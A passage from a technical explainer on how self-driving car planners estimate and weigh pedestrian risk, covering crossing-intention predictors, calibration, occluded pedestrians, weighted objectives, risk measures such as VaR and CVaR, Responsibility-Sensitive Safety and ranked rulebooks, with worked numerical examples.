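The researchers fitted the model to one 25-year-old volunteer, who drove a simulated track 20 times, ten at his normal pace and ten at a faster one. They compared the model's driving with published studies of seven situations, including bends, narrow lanes, parked cars and oncoming traffic. The simulated driver cut corners and slowed for tight bends, as people do. It drove faster in wide lanes, moved away from parked cars, and followed other cars at a nearly constant time interval, though a longer one than the average human driver leaves. The comparisons covered trends, such as whether speed rises with lane width, not exact paths. The model reproduced trends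 in other people's driving despite being fitted to one man, which is impressive, but the constants fitted to him are a poor guide to how much risk drivers in general accept.

None of the seven situations involved a pedestrian. The model also does badly at intersections, where the extra open road lowers the perceived risk and the simulated driver speeds up. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding artificial costs for intersections, traffic lights and crosswalks. The model would also need to include uncertainty about where other people will go. In the example, the pedestrian is 4.5 m from the centre line of the car's path. If σ is 1.5 m at that distance, the field there is about 1 percent of its height on the centre line, so the model would hardly react to someone who could be in front of the car in 2.5 seconds. The threshold is also in the model's own units, so engineers cannot compare it with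 a collision probability.

### Putting perceived risk into a planner

Dang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy-Inspired Cognitive Risk Integration for AV Navigation in Pedestrian-Rich Environments*, built a planner that combines physical risk with uncertainty about what people will do. To calculate the physical risk ψ, they first adjust the distance d to another road user according to how that person is moving:

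d_v = d × (1 + tanh(γ₁k(v|cos φ| + |a|))), and ψ = 1 / (1 + γ₂d_v)

Here v and a are the other person's speed and acceleration, and φ is the angle between their direction of travel and the line from them to the car. The value of k is −1 if they are approaching and 1 if they are moving away, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. A person approaching quickly therefore counts as closer than they are.

The uncertainty part uses an idea from the free energy principle, a theory in which the brain predicts what it will sense and revises its beliefs to reduce surprise. The planner predicts each pedestrian's speed as a bell curve and represents the observed speed as another. The mismatch between them, u, is their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If both curves have the same standard deviation σ, u is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². The combined risk is ψ(1 + λu), where λ sets how much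 the mismatch increases the risk.

Suppose the car expects a pedestrian to walk at 1.4 m/s, σ is 0.5 m/s and λ is 0.5. If the pedestrian walks at 1.0 m/s, u is 0.32 and the physical risk is multiplied by 1.16. If they stop, u is 3.92 and the multiplier is 2.96. Someone who stops at the kerb may therefore receive a higher risk score just as they become less likely to be hit. The multiplier makes sense as a way to direct attention, since a person who has just behaved unexpectedly may do so again, but the resulting score is a poor estimate of collision probability.

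The score controls attention, meaning how strongly each pedestrian influences a neural network that learns to drive by trial and error in simulation. Dang and colleagues do not spell out the network's reward, which is where the penalty for hitting someone belongs.

They took 78 encounters between one vehicle and three pedestrians from recordings of a shared street in Hamburg, and kept 23 percent for testing, or about 18. They compared the planner with an earlier one that also uses uncertainty, with two simpler versions of their own, and with the recorded human drivers:

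| Driver | Collision rate | Collisions implied by 18 tests | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 6% | 1 | 4.5 m/s |
| Same network, all pedestrians weighted equally | 11% | 2 | 4.0 m/s |
| Earlier uncertainty-aware planner | 17% | 3 | 4.1 m/s |
| Version without the interaction network | 22% | 4 | 4.3 m/s |
| Human drivers | 0% | 0 | 2.9 m/s |

The difference between one collision and two, three or four could easily be luck. The simulated pedestrians also used the same kind of risk score to avoid the car, which real pedestrians may not do. Even the best collision rate is more than 100,000 times the illustrative risk budget, so the experiment can help compare designs but can't show that any of them is safe.

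The human drivers were about a third slower than the full planner, but they hit nobody, while the planner had a collision. The planner's speed therefore does not make it better than the human drivers. In one encounter, the human driver stopped for a pedestrian who had already stopped to let the car pass, while the planner saved time by slowing down and passing behind two of the pedestrians.

### Which habits to copy

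Slowing early and passing behind a pedestrian, who is by then walking away, is worth copying, provided the car leaves more room than many people do. Designers can also copy how drivers steer away from parked cars, or slow down when there is no room to do so. Creeping forward can be reasonable too if the car is slow enough. At 1 m/s, a car that brakes hard after a 0.2-second delay stops in less than 0.3 m.

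Self-driving cars should not copy the bad habit of accepting shorter gaps after a long wait, because waiting does not make a gap safer. If a 5-second gap is safe enough after 20 seconds of waiting, it was safe enough when the car arrived. However, a car that keeps the same minimum gap may block a busy junction for a long time. The car should also not drive faster past a lone pedestrian than past a group. According to *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China*, some drivers accelerate to discourage people from crossing, while others fail to yield because they misjudge what a pedestrian intends to do.

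Some close calls happen because the driver wasn't looking. NITC's *Improved Pedestrian Safety at Signalized Intersections Operating the Flashing Yellow Arrow* reports a simulator experiment in which 27 people made 620 left turns. Between 4 and 7 percent of drivers did not focus on the pedestrians in the crosswalk, and drivers spent less time looking at pedestrians when there was more oncoming traffic. A planner should not copy the small margins that result from inattention.

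Other small margins depend on an understanding between two people. At zebra crossings without signals, drivers usually yield to a pedestrian who steps onto the road or clearly shows that they want to cross, often through eye contact, according to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018). A recording may show the driver slowing and the pedestrian walking but miss the eye contact they used to agree on who would go first. Pedestrians cannot make that eye contact with a car that has nobody in the driver's seat.

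Local custom is just as hard to detect with a camera or lidar. In a city where only 16 percent of drivers yield, pedestrians learn to wait, and drivers come to rely on that. A car trained on those drivers' behavior would also drive as if pedestrians will wait, even in a city where pedestrians expect cars to stop.

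## Estimating whether a pedestrian will step out

A driver approaching an occupied crosswalk guesses what the people on it will do next, and a self-driving car's planner needs that guess as a number. In the example, the pedestrian will be in the car's path after 2.5 seconds if they keep walking, and will never reach it if they stop at the kerb. Software called the predictor gives each outcome a probability.

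A pedestrian may want to cross and still wait for the car. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, notes that only some datasets label wanting to cross separately from crossing. Most predictors estimate whether the person will actually start to cross one to two seconds from now, which can depend on what the car does in the meantime.

### What the predictor works from

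Most predictors start with a box around the pedestrian in each camera image. Changes in the box's position and size show which way the person is moving and how fast. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds the positions of 17 points on the body, a close-up image, estimates of distance, and a map that labels parts of the scene. Posture is especially useful when someone is standing still, because they may lean forward or turn their head before the box moves. Looking at a car is ambiguous, though, because people do it both before stepping out and when they have decided to let the car pass.

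The pedestrian's surroundings help to settle such cases. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) measures the distance and angle from the pedestrian to the road, the pavement, the two most prominent vehicles and the two most prominent other pedestrians. Other pedestrians matter because groups tend to step out together. Neither design has a separate input for the pedestrian signal, which may be the most useful clue at a signalised crosswalk. A car can supply this input if it knows which signal controls the crosswalk.

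The car's own speed is a strong clue to whether a pedestrian will cross. When Landry and Akhloufi removed it from the inputs, their predictor identified 76 percent of crossing pedestrians on one dataset, down from 88 percent. Pedestrians respond to speed, but the recordings come from cars with human drivers, who may have started braking because they expected the person to cross. In that case the predictor is partly relying on the driver's guess. A self-driving car's speed comes from its own planner, so holding speed could lower the predicted chance of crossing, which would seem to justify holding speed.

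### JAAD and PIE

Researchers test most of these predictors on two public datasets filmed from moving cars. JAAD (Joint Attention for Autonomous Driving) has 346 short clips from North America and Europe in varied weather. Its labels include a box around each pedestrian, behaviour tags, and whether the person crosses, but they give the car's speed only in words such as "moving slow". PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has six hours of footage, all filmed in Toronto in clear weather. It includes the car's measured speed and location, and has separate labels for intending to cross and crossing.

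JAAD comes in two versions. The behaviour subset consists mostly of people who are crossing or about to cross. According to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), the full set adds 2,100 visible pedestrians who are away from the road and not crossing, and most of these should be easy to classify. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts in the first two columns below. The last column shows how often a program would be right if it always gave the more common answer.

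| Dataset | Pedestrian samples | Crossing | Accuracy of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 1,842 | 512 | 72% |
| JAAD, full set | 2,580 | 490 | 81% |
| JAAD, behaviour subset | 648 | 402 | 62% |

### How accurate the predictors are

The earliest predictors classified a single image. Later ones used recurrent networks, which process frames in order. Graph networks followed, representing the links between body joints or between road users. Many recent designs use transformers, which compare every part of a sequence with every other part. Landry and Akhloufi's transformer was right 93 percent of the time on PIE and 89 percent on the full JAAD set. Rahman and colleagues reached 92 percent on PIE but only about 73 percent on JAAD's behaviour subset, which has fewer easy cases.

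Since 2023, researchers have also tried vision-language models, which are trained on images and text from many fields and can answer questions about a picture. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, asked GPT-4V whether a marked pedestrian intended to cross. With a simple question, the model's accuracy was 54 percent. Telling it to look at posture raised this to 62 percent, and describing how the car's speed had changed raised it to 72 percent. They chose the wording using the same validation samples, so these scores probably overstate the model's accuracy.

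Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Seeing Beyond Frames*, gave short JAAD clips to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without training it for the task. It was right 73 percent of the time on the behaviour subset. When it answered "crossing", it was right 96 percent of the time, but it missed almost a third of the people who crossed. These figures imply that roughly four in five people in the test crossed, so always answering "crossing" would have scored slightly higher. Gemini also answered with a single word, which a planner cannot use as a probability.

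Vision-language models predict pedestrian crossing better when they are trained further for the task. In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of first-person video, models without this training did worse than a specialised predictor, but the best of the further-trained models beat it by 9 percent. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* that their lightweight model outperformed recent vision-language models on another dataset, PSI 1.0.

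In *VLM-VPI*, Pu, Xie and Liu (2026) connected a vision-language model to a simulated car. The vision-language model described the scene in words, and a separate text-only language model used that description and the recorded movements to judge whether the pedestrian would yield. The system was right in 92.3 percent of 112 simulated scenarios and in 21 of 24 real ones (87.5 percent) from the PIE dataset. With so few real scenarios, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 69 to 96 percent. In 200 simulated cases, the system also cut conflicts from 124 to 33, but it used wider braking margins for children and older people, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

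Accuracy is a poor guide to safety because it counts all mistakes equally. Failing to predict that someone will step out can kill them, while a false alarm usually delays the car by a few seconds. In Landry and Akhloufi's comparison of 16 predictors, PedFormer had the highest accuracy on the full JAAD set, at 93 percent, but missed 54 percent of the people who crossed. Landry and Akhloufi's own predictor was less accurate but missed only 18 percent.

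The prediction must also arrive while the car can still stop gently. The standard test gives the predictor 0.53 seconds of video, and Landry and Akhloufi's predictor takes another 0.2 seconds to process it on a consumer graphics card, not counting the time needed to detect the pedestrian. If the pedestrian comes into view when the car in the example is 15 m away, the first prediction arrives after about 0.73 seconds, leaving about a quarter of a second to start a gentle stop. Rahman and colleagues' predictor needs only 17 milliseconds per sample.

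The test sets are also far too small to justify giving up braking room. Azarmi and colleagues list 719 test samples in PIE. Even if a predictor got every one right, we could be 95 percent confident only that its error rate was below about 1 in 240. The illustrative risk budget allows one such error in two million, so a predictor can help a planner decide when to slow down but cannot replace the ability to stop.

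### Updating on a look and a lean

Suppose that 10 percent of people standing at a certain kerb cross in front of an approaching car. This starting estimate is called the prior. The camera then picks up a look towards the car and a forward lean, which 60 percent of those who cross show and 10 percent of those who do not. Among 1,000 people at this kerb, 100 cross and 60 of them look and lean. Of the 900 who stay, 90 do the same. So 60 of the 150 people who look and lean go on to cross:

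P(cross | look and lean) = (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40

This calculation is Bayes' rule, and its result is called the posterior. The cue is six times as common among people who cross as among people who wait, but this person is still more likely to wait. If the camera has a clear view and detects no look or lean, the probability of crossing falls to 0.04 / 0.85, or about 5 percent.

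The prior can depend on the signal phase. If the walk signal is on and 80 percent of people at the kerb cross, the same look and lean raise the probability of crossing to 96 percent.

The rule gives wrong probabilities when software counts the same evidence twice. The next image, taken a tenth of a second later, shows the same person still leaning. If the software treats this as an independent cue, the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and a third image raises it to 0.96, although the pedestrian has done nothing new. Software that updates frame by frame has to account for this repeated evidence, and for people changing their minds between frames.

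### When the probabilities are wrong

A predictor is calibrated if 40 percent of the people to whom it gives a 40 percent chance of crossing do cross. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a paper about drivers changing lanes, sets out a standard check that works equally well for pedestrians. Engineers sort the predictions into ten bins by probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with how often the event happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

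ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |freq_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, and freq_b and conf_b are the event's frequency and the average prediction in that bin. A small ECE can hide a large error in one bin. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pedestrians receive a prediction of 0.05 and 6 percent of them cross, while the other 100 receive 0.40 and 60 percent of them cross. The ECE is only 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, but the predictions are 20 percentage points too low for the people most likely to step out.

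Such an error leads to bad decisions even when the objective function is sound. The stricter of the earlier pairs of weights assigns 1,000,000 points to a collision and 3 points to slowing down. Suppose that when the car holds its speed a little longer and the pedestrian crosses, the car fails to brake in time once in 100,000 cases. With a true crossing probability of 0.40, the expected penalty for holding speed is 0.40 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 4 points, so the planner should slow down. If the predictor estimates the probability at 0.10, the calculated penalty is 1 point and the planner holds its speed. The collision risk is then 4 in a million, although the weights are meant to allow no more than 3 in a million.

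A common training method can cause the opposite error. Because most people in the datasets do not cross, researchers often give the crossing examples extra weight, as both Gesnouin and colleagues and Landry and Akhloufi did. If the weights make the two groups count equally, the network learns as though half of all pedestrians crossed. With a prior of 0.50 instead of 0.10, the look and lean would produce a probability of 0.86, more than twice the correct figure, and the car would brake for many people who were only waiting. Engineers can correct the output afterwards if they know how often people cross at that place.

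Overconfidence is another common fault, and engineers can often reduce it. *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021) reports an expected calibration error of 8.6 percent for forecasts of where pedestrians would go. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, reduced the error to 6.4 percent. Training the network on slightly blurred positions reduced it to 4.6 percent.

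A predictor calibrated in one city may be poorly calibrated in another. Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven predictors on one dataset and tested them on another, and some did worse than random guessing. They also averaged the predictions of versions trained on different datasets. After this averaging, two recurrent networks were almost equally good at ranking pedestrians in the full JAAD set by how likely they were to cross, but the largest calibration error in any bin was 38 points for one and 16 for the other.

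Landry and Akhloufi trained their predictor on both datasets together, without the car's speed as an input. It then identified 62 percent of the people who crossed in JAAD, down from 82 percent. Removing speed alone had not lowered that figure, so the drop seems to come from mixing the datasets. An older predictor trained in the same way labelled everyone in JAAD as about to cross. Ashayer and colleagues add a detector that flags scenes unlike those in the training data. When it flags a scene, a planner could slow the car and ignore the predicted probability.

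### Why one predicted path is not enough

Suppose the pedestrian in the example has a 40 percent chance of walking on and a 60 percent chance of stopping where they are, 3.5 m from the car's path. If the predictor reports only the most likely future, it predicts that they will stop, and the planner drives through at 6 m/s. If it averages the two futures, the pedestrian's predicted position after 2.5 seconds is 2.1 m from the car's path, where they will not be in either case, and the planner still detects no conflict. The planner has to check each of the car's possible trajectories against both futures and weight the results by their probabilities.

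This is harder to learn from recordings because each one shows only what the pedestrian did, not what they might have done. Someone standing still can also suddenly cross, and someone halfway across can turn back, as Pu and colleagues point out. A predictor therefore needs to allow for both crossing and not crossing, even when the person's movement clearly suggests one.

A predictor should also give unusual behaviour some probability. If it gives crossing outside a crosswalk a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the evidence. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the look and lean raise the probability to about 0.6 percent. If the person then steps off the kerb, and that step is 100 times as common among people who cross as among those who don't, the probability rises to about 38 percent. The software in the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 made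 no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks.

The minimum probability adds to the freezing robot problem. If thirty people each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of stepping out, the chance that at least one of them does is about 3 percent. The car can usually keep going, though, if it leaves enough room to brake when someone takes a first step.

### Planning for people the car cannot see

None of these predictors can assess a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, so the planner has to allow for people who might be there. In Santa Monica in 2026, a child ran out from behind a parked vehicle in front of a Waymo car. The simplest method is to assume that someone is always about to emerge at the worst possible moment. This is safe if the assumed pedestrian is fast enough, but the car then has to crawl along any street lined with parked cars. The alternative is to estimate how likely a person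 is to appear and limit the resulting risk.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, do this with a table of safety probabilities. They simulate many approaches from different distances and speeds, with pedestrians emerging at random times and the car braking once it sees them. The share of runs without a collision is Ψ, the probability of staying safe from that position and speed. If Ψ is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk the designers will tolerate, the car drives normally. If it is lower, the controller picks the acceleration u closest to normal driving that satisfies

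(dΨ/dv) × u + (dΨ/dp) × v ≥ −0.2 × (Ψ − (1 − ε))

Here v is the car's speed and p is its position along the road. The left side is how fast the safety probability is changing, and the right side is how fast it has to recover. Suppose ε is 0.05 and Ψ has fallen to 0.90, so the right side is 0.01 per second. Suppose also that the car is moving at 6 m/s, and that Ψ drops by 0.04 for each extra metre per second of speed and by 0.005 for each metre closer the car gets. The condition is then −0.04u − 0.03 ≥ 0.01, so the car has to brake at 1 m/s² or more.

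The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with pedestrians walking at 1 m/s from behind a parked truck. They ran each controller 50 times in each of several settings. These are the results when the car started 120 m away at 6 m/s with ε set to 0.05:

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on hidden risk (Wang and colleagues) | 98% | 23.5 s |
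| Brakes whenever it detects any hidden risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Always stops at the intersection | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Plans for the worst-case hidden pedestrian | 90% | 29.2 s |
| Holds its speed until it sees someone | 74% | 9.3 s |
| Neural network trained on expert driving | 70% | 19.1 s |

Across all settings, the new controller avoided a collision in 98 to 100 percent of runs, although the difference between 98 and 96 percent is a single collision. It was also faster than the other cautious methods. The worst-case planner did badly partly because its model of how the car moves was inaccurate. The experiment supports limiting hidden risk, but the tolerance it used, 0.05, was very loose, at 100,000 times the illustrative risk budget. Matching that budget would require about two million simulated runs for each combination of position and speed to see even one collision on average. The probabilities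 also depend on how often pedestrians appear and how fast they move, and a running child moves much faster than 1 m/s.

Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, turn hidden danger into a cost. They place imaginary vehicles in lanes that the car cannot see and use a generative model to produce paths for them, steering some towards a conflict with the car. Each half-metre square of the map then gets a risk value R, which combines how much traffic may pass through it with how often that traffic would come close to the car's own path. A neural network learns to estimate these values from the road map and the car's field of view in about 7 milliseconds. The planner adds the following term to its costs for smoothness, progress and visible obstacles:

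C_risk = Σ R_i × v_i²

The sum runs over the points of the trajectory, and v_i is the speed at each one. At a point where R is 0.5, driving at 6 m/s adds 18 to the sum, while 3 m/s adds 4.5. The speed is squared because braking distance and impact energy grow with the square of speed. The term rewards slowing down before a blind spot without requiring the car to stop. But R is a relative score between 0 and 1, not a collision probability, so engineers cannot compare it directly with a risk budget.

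Jia and colleagues tested the planner on 100 scenes from Waymo's public driving recordings. The lowest time to collision in each scene averaged 7.72 seconds, compared with 4.32 seconds for a planner that predicted the paths of hidden vehicles and 3.59 seconds for one that ignored them. A version trained only on the original recordings averaged 4.91 seconds, which suggests that the planner learned something from the generated conflicts that it could rarely learn from ordinary driving. However, the other vehicles did not react to the car, and none of the four measures counted delay, so some of the gain may come from driving more slowly.

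The hidden road users in this study were all vehicles in traffic lanes, so a van that hides only the kerb would add nothing to the map. To use the method at a crosswalk, engineers would have to place imaginary pedestrians along the kerb and between parked cars, and estimate how often someone steps out there. Outside a school, that rate is very different at three in the afternoon than at midnight.

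## Writing the objective: weights, limits and ranked rules

Once the planner has estimated the probability that the pedestrian will keep walking, its objective function has to weigh that risk against delay, comfort and traffic law. Engineers can add these factors into one score, set limits that no trajectory may exceed, or rank the aims so that comfort counts only when choosing between equally safe trajectories. Many planners combine these methods.

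### Weights are exchange rates

The weighted sum is the most common form:

J = w_c·P + w_t·T + w_a·A + w_l·L

Here P is the probability of a collision, T is the delay in seconds, A measures discomfort and L measures violations of traffic law. The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest J. Doubling all four weights changes none of its decisions, so only the ratios between them matter. The ratio w_t / w_c is the added collision probability that the planner will accept to save one second.

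Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each second of delay and 10,000 points for a collision. A car at a crosswalk can go now, with collision probability P, or wait 4 seconds. Waiting adds 4 points and going adds an expected 10,000 × P, so the planner goes whenever P is below 4 in 10,000. That threshold is 800 times the illustrative risk budget of 5 in 10 million. To meet the budget, the collision weight has to be 4 / 0.0000005 = 8 million.

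Even that weight meets the budget only when the wait is 4 seconds or less. At a crowded corner where giving way would take 40 seconds, the planner accepts a risk of 5 in a million, ten times the budget. Having more people behind them doesn't make the person on the crosswalk any safer, but under the weighted sum the planner accepts more risk to that person because the wait is longer. Engineers could raise the collision weight to 80 million to meet the budget at this corner. At quiet crosswalks, the planner would then wait half a second to avoid any risk above about 6 in a billion.

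Adding other terms also changes how much risk the planner accepts. Suppose engineers add 2 points for the discomfort of stopping and 4 points for delaying the driver behind. Waiting 4 seconds now carries a penalty of 10 points, and with a collision weight of 8 million the planner accepts a risk of 1.25 in a million, two and a half times the budget. If engineers add a comfort term because passengers complain about the braking, they also make the car more dangerous to pedestrians, even though the collision weight stays the same.

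Weights also obscure priorities. If the penalty for driving onto an occupied crosswalk is 50 points, the planner will do it to save 51 seconds, even if the whole team believes yielding comes first. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) note in *Lexicographic Descent* that, outside some special cases, any finite weighted sum allows a high priority to be traded for a low one. Very large weights reduce the problem but make the sum harder to optimise. A planner that improves a trajectory through small adjustments follows the slope of J, and a collision weight of 8 million can make that slope so steep that the calculation becomes unstable.

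The weighted sum always produces an answer and is quick to calculate. Engineers can read its trade-offs from the weights, whether they chose them or learned them from human driving. They can also check the whole sum by finding its indifference point, the crash probability at which it scores driving and staying parked equally.

### Limits on risk

A chance constraint takes collision risk out of the sum and limits it directly:

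minimise w_t·T + w_a·A + w_l·L, subject to P(collision) ≤ ε

If ε is 5 in 10 million, the limit is the same whether the wait is 4 seconds or 40. But a chance constraint treats a bump at walking pace and a fatal impact as equally bad. To distinguish them, engineers can give each possible outcome a penalty, such as the square of the speed at impact.

Suppose a planner simulates 1,000 futures for one trajectory. In 995 of them there is no collision, in three the car hits the pedestrian at 3 m/s (a cost of 9 each), and in two it hits them at 6 m/s (36 each). The average cost is 99 / 1,000 = 0.099. Two other measures concentrate on the bad outcomes. Value at risk (VaR) is the cost that the outcome stays at or below with probability α:

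VaR_α(f) = min { d : Pr(f ≤ d) ≥ α }

In the example, VaR is 0 at α = 0.99, because more than 99 percent of the futures have no collision. At α = 0.996 it is 9. A chance constraint is the same as requiring VaR to be zero. If VaR is zero at α = 0.999, the probability of a collision is at most 0.001.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst outcomes:

CVaR_α(f) = min over β of { β + E[max(f − β, 0)] / (1 − α) }

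At α = 0.99, CVaR is the average cost of the worst ten of the 1,000 futures. Five of them have zero cost and the other five total 99, so CVaR is 9.9. If the two faster impacts happened at 12 m/s instead of 6 m/s, CVaR would rise to 31.5, while VaR at 0.996 would still be 9. CVaR therefore reflects how bad the worst crashes are, which VaR can fail to do.

CVaR is less useful when crashes are very rare. If collisions happen in fewer than 1 percent of futures, CVaR at 0.99 is the average cost multiplied by 100, so it ranks trajectories in the same order as the average. Self-driving cars have to operate far below that collision rate. To focus CVaR on outcomes as rare as the risk budget allows, engineers would have to set α at 0.9999995, and a planner would need millions of simulated futures to estimate it.

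Limits can also be impossible to meet. If a child runs out 3 m in front of a car moving at 6 m/s, every trajectory may exceed ε, and a planner with only a chance constraint cannot choose among them. It needs a second rule to pick the least bad one. When no trajectory meets the limit, the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues ranks them by risk alone.

### Why overlapping paths are not crashes

To apply any of these limits, the planner needs the probability of a crash. An easy mistake is to use the probability that the car's planned path and the pedestrian's predicted path overlap. In the example, if there is a 40 percent chance that the pedestrian walks on, a trajectory that holds 6 m/s hits them in 40 percent of the predicted futures. A planner that treats this as the crash probability will reject the trajectory under any sensible limit, even though the car is still 15 m away. In a crowd,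 such a planner will often freeze.

Because the car replans, a crash happens only if the pedestrian walks on and the car also fails to stop:

P(crash) = P(pedestrian walks on) × P(car fails to stop in time, given that they walk on)

With the failure rate used earlier, 5 in a million, the crash probability is 0.4 × 0.000005, or 2 in a million. This is 200,000 times lower than the probability of overlap but still four times the risk budget, so the planner should slow the car and leave more room.

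The probability of failing to stop rises as the car gets closer. Two seconds into the example, when even hard braking is too late, the crash probability is close to the probability that the pedestrian walks on, unless the car can steer clear. To keep enough room to brake, the planner can plan the same motion for the first half second in both cases, then branch so that the car continues if the pedestrian waits and stops if they walk on. The planner can then apply its limit to the whole branching plan.

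### Minimum distances

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, sets minimum distances instead of limiting probabilities. A car driving at speed v_r behind another car at speed v_f must keep a distance of at least

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max)

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, and b_min is the braking it must then apply. b_max is the front car's hardest possible braking. At this distance, the rear car can stop in time even if the front car brakes at b_max.

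Suppose both cars are moving at 6 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 3 + 0.25 + 6.125 − 2.25 = 7.1 m. For a stationary obstacle, v_f is zero and the minimum distance rises to 9.4 m. If we treat the occupied crosswalk in the example as a stationary obstacle, the car comes within 9.4 m of it after 0.94 seconds and then has to respond.

The formula is fast to calculate and easy to audit, and it works without predicting what the pedestrian will do. But its inputs determine how much risk the car takes. If designers assume that the car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², which might be wrong on a wet road, the required distance to a stationary obstacle falls to 7.3 m, and the car can hold its speed for another third of a second.

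RSS also distinguishes collisions that a car causes from those that others cause. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) reproduces this idea by giving higher priority to avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault. In the paper's simulation, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in each lane, and both move towards it at 1 m/s. The car can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it cannot avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because this gave it more distance to brake and lowered the expected speed at impact. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

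The planner therefore chose a harder crash to avoid blame. At a crosswalk, the same priority could make the car treat a serious injury to someone crossing against the signal as less important than a minor collision that was the car's fault. This priority is much harsher than the responsibility discount described earlier, which reduces the weight of a person's risk without letting blame override harm completely.

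### Ranked rules

Censi and colleagues developed a method called a rulebook for the cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv. Each rule gives a trajectory a violation score of zero or more, based on what the car and everyone around it do. The rulebook orders the rules by priority. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

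Even when every option is bad, a planner using a rulebook picks the least bad one, so the violation scores have to show how bad each option is. For example, a speeding score should depend on how long and how far the car exceeds the limit, because a flat 1 point for any speeding gives the planner no reason to slow down once the car is over the limit. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

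Some rules can have equal priority, and others can have no order between them. In one of the simulations, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane-keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more space. When lane-keeping ranked higher, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer. A regulator who accepts either result can leave the two rules unordered and let each manufacturer choose.

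Engineers can merge rules of equal priority into one rule by adding their scores, with a weight on each. A rulebook therefore still allows weighted trade-offs, but only between rules at the same priority level. In another simulation, Censi and colleagues merged a penalty for changing lanes close to an intersection with a penalty for turning sharply, and changing their relative weights changed the car's path.

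In 2019, nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in around a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order below that open to discussion. They thought national or global regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, because engineers should not make those choices alone.

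A planner with ranked rules still needs a way to find a trajectory. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that first searches for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes rules according to their priority and minimises the resulting violations. In the paper's example, a pedestrian walks into the car's lane, and the car cannot avoid a collision while staying in its lane and above the minimum speed. The reasonable response is to slow below the minimum, leave the lane, or do both.

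Xiao and colleagues use barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety margin can shrink, to enforce clearance rules. In a simple version, a car's speed towards a crosswalk in m/s can be at most 0.4 times the remaining distance in metres. The limit is 6 m/s at 15 m and 3.6 m/s at 9 m. The car in the example would therefore have to start braking immediately, at 2.4 m/s².

They also score violations separately for each pedestrian, and designers can then add the scores or take the highest. Taking the highest keeps a serious violation against one pedestrian from being diluted, as it would be if the scores were averaged across a crowd.

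### Four ways past a group of pedestrians

The original rulebook compares outcomes after they have happened, but a planner has to choose before it knows what the pedestrians will do. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, published in March 2026, gives each rule a risk measure ρ, such as the average, VaR or CVaR, and a threshold γ. The violation score becomes

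r_risk = max(ρ(r) − γ, 0)

All trajectories with a risk at or below the threshold score zero, so lower-priority rules decide between them.

In the paper's example, a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a two-lane road, and a group of pedestrians is on the sidewalk 25 m ahead. There are four possible scenarios:

- Nobody enters the road (98 percent).
- Someone enters whatever the car does, for example by tripping (0.1 percent).
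- Someone enters if the car slows at all, because they think it is yielding (0.9 percent).
- Someone enters only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² (1 percent).

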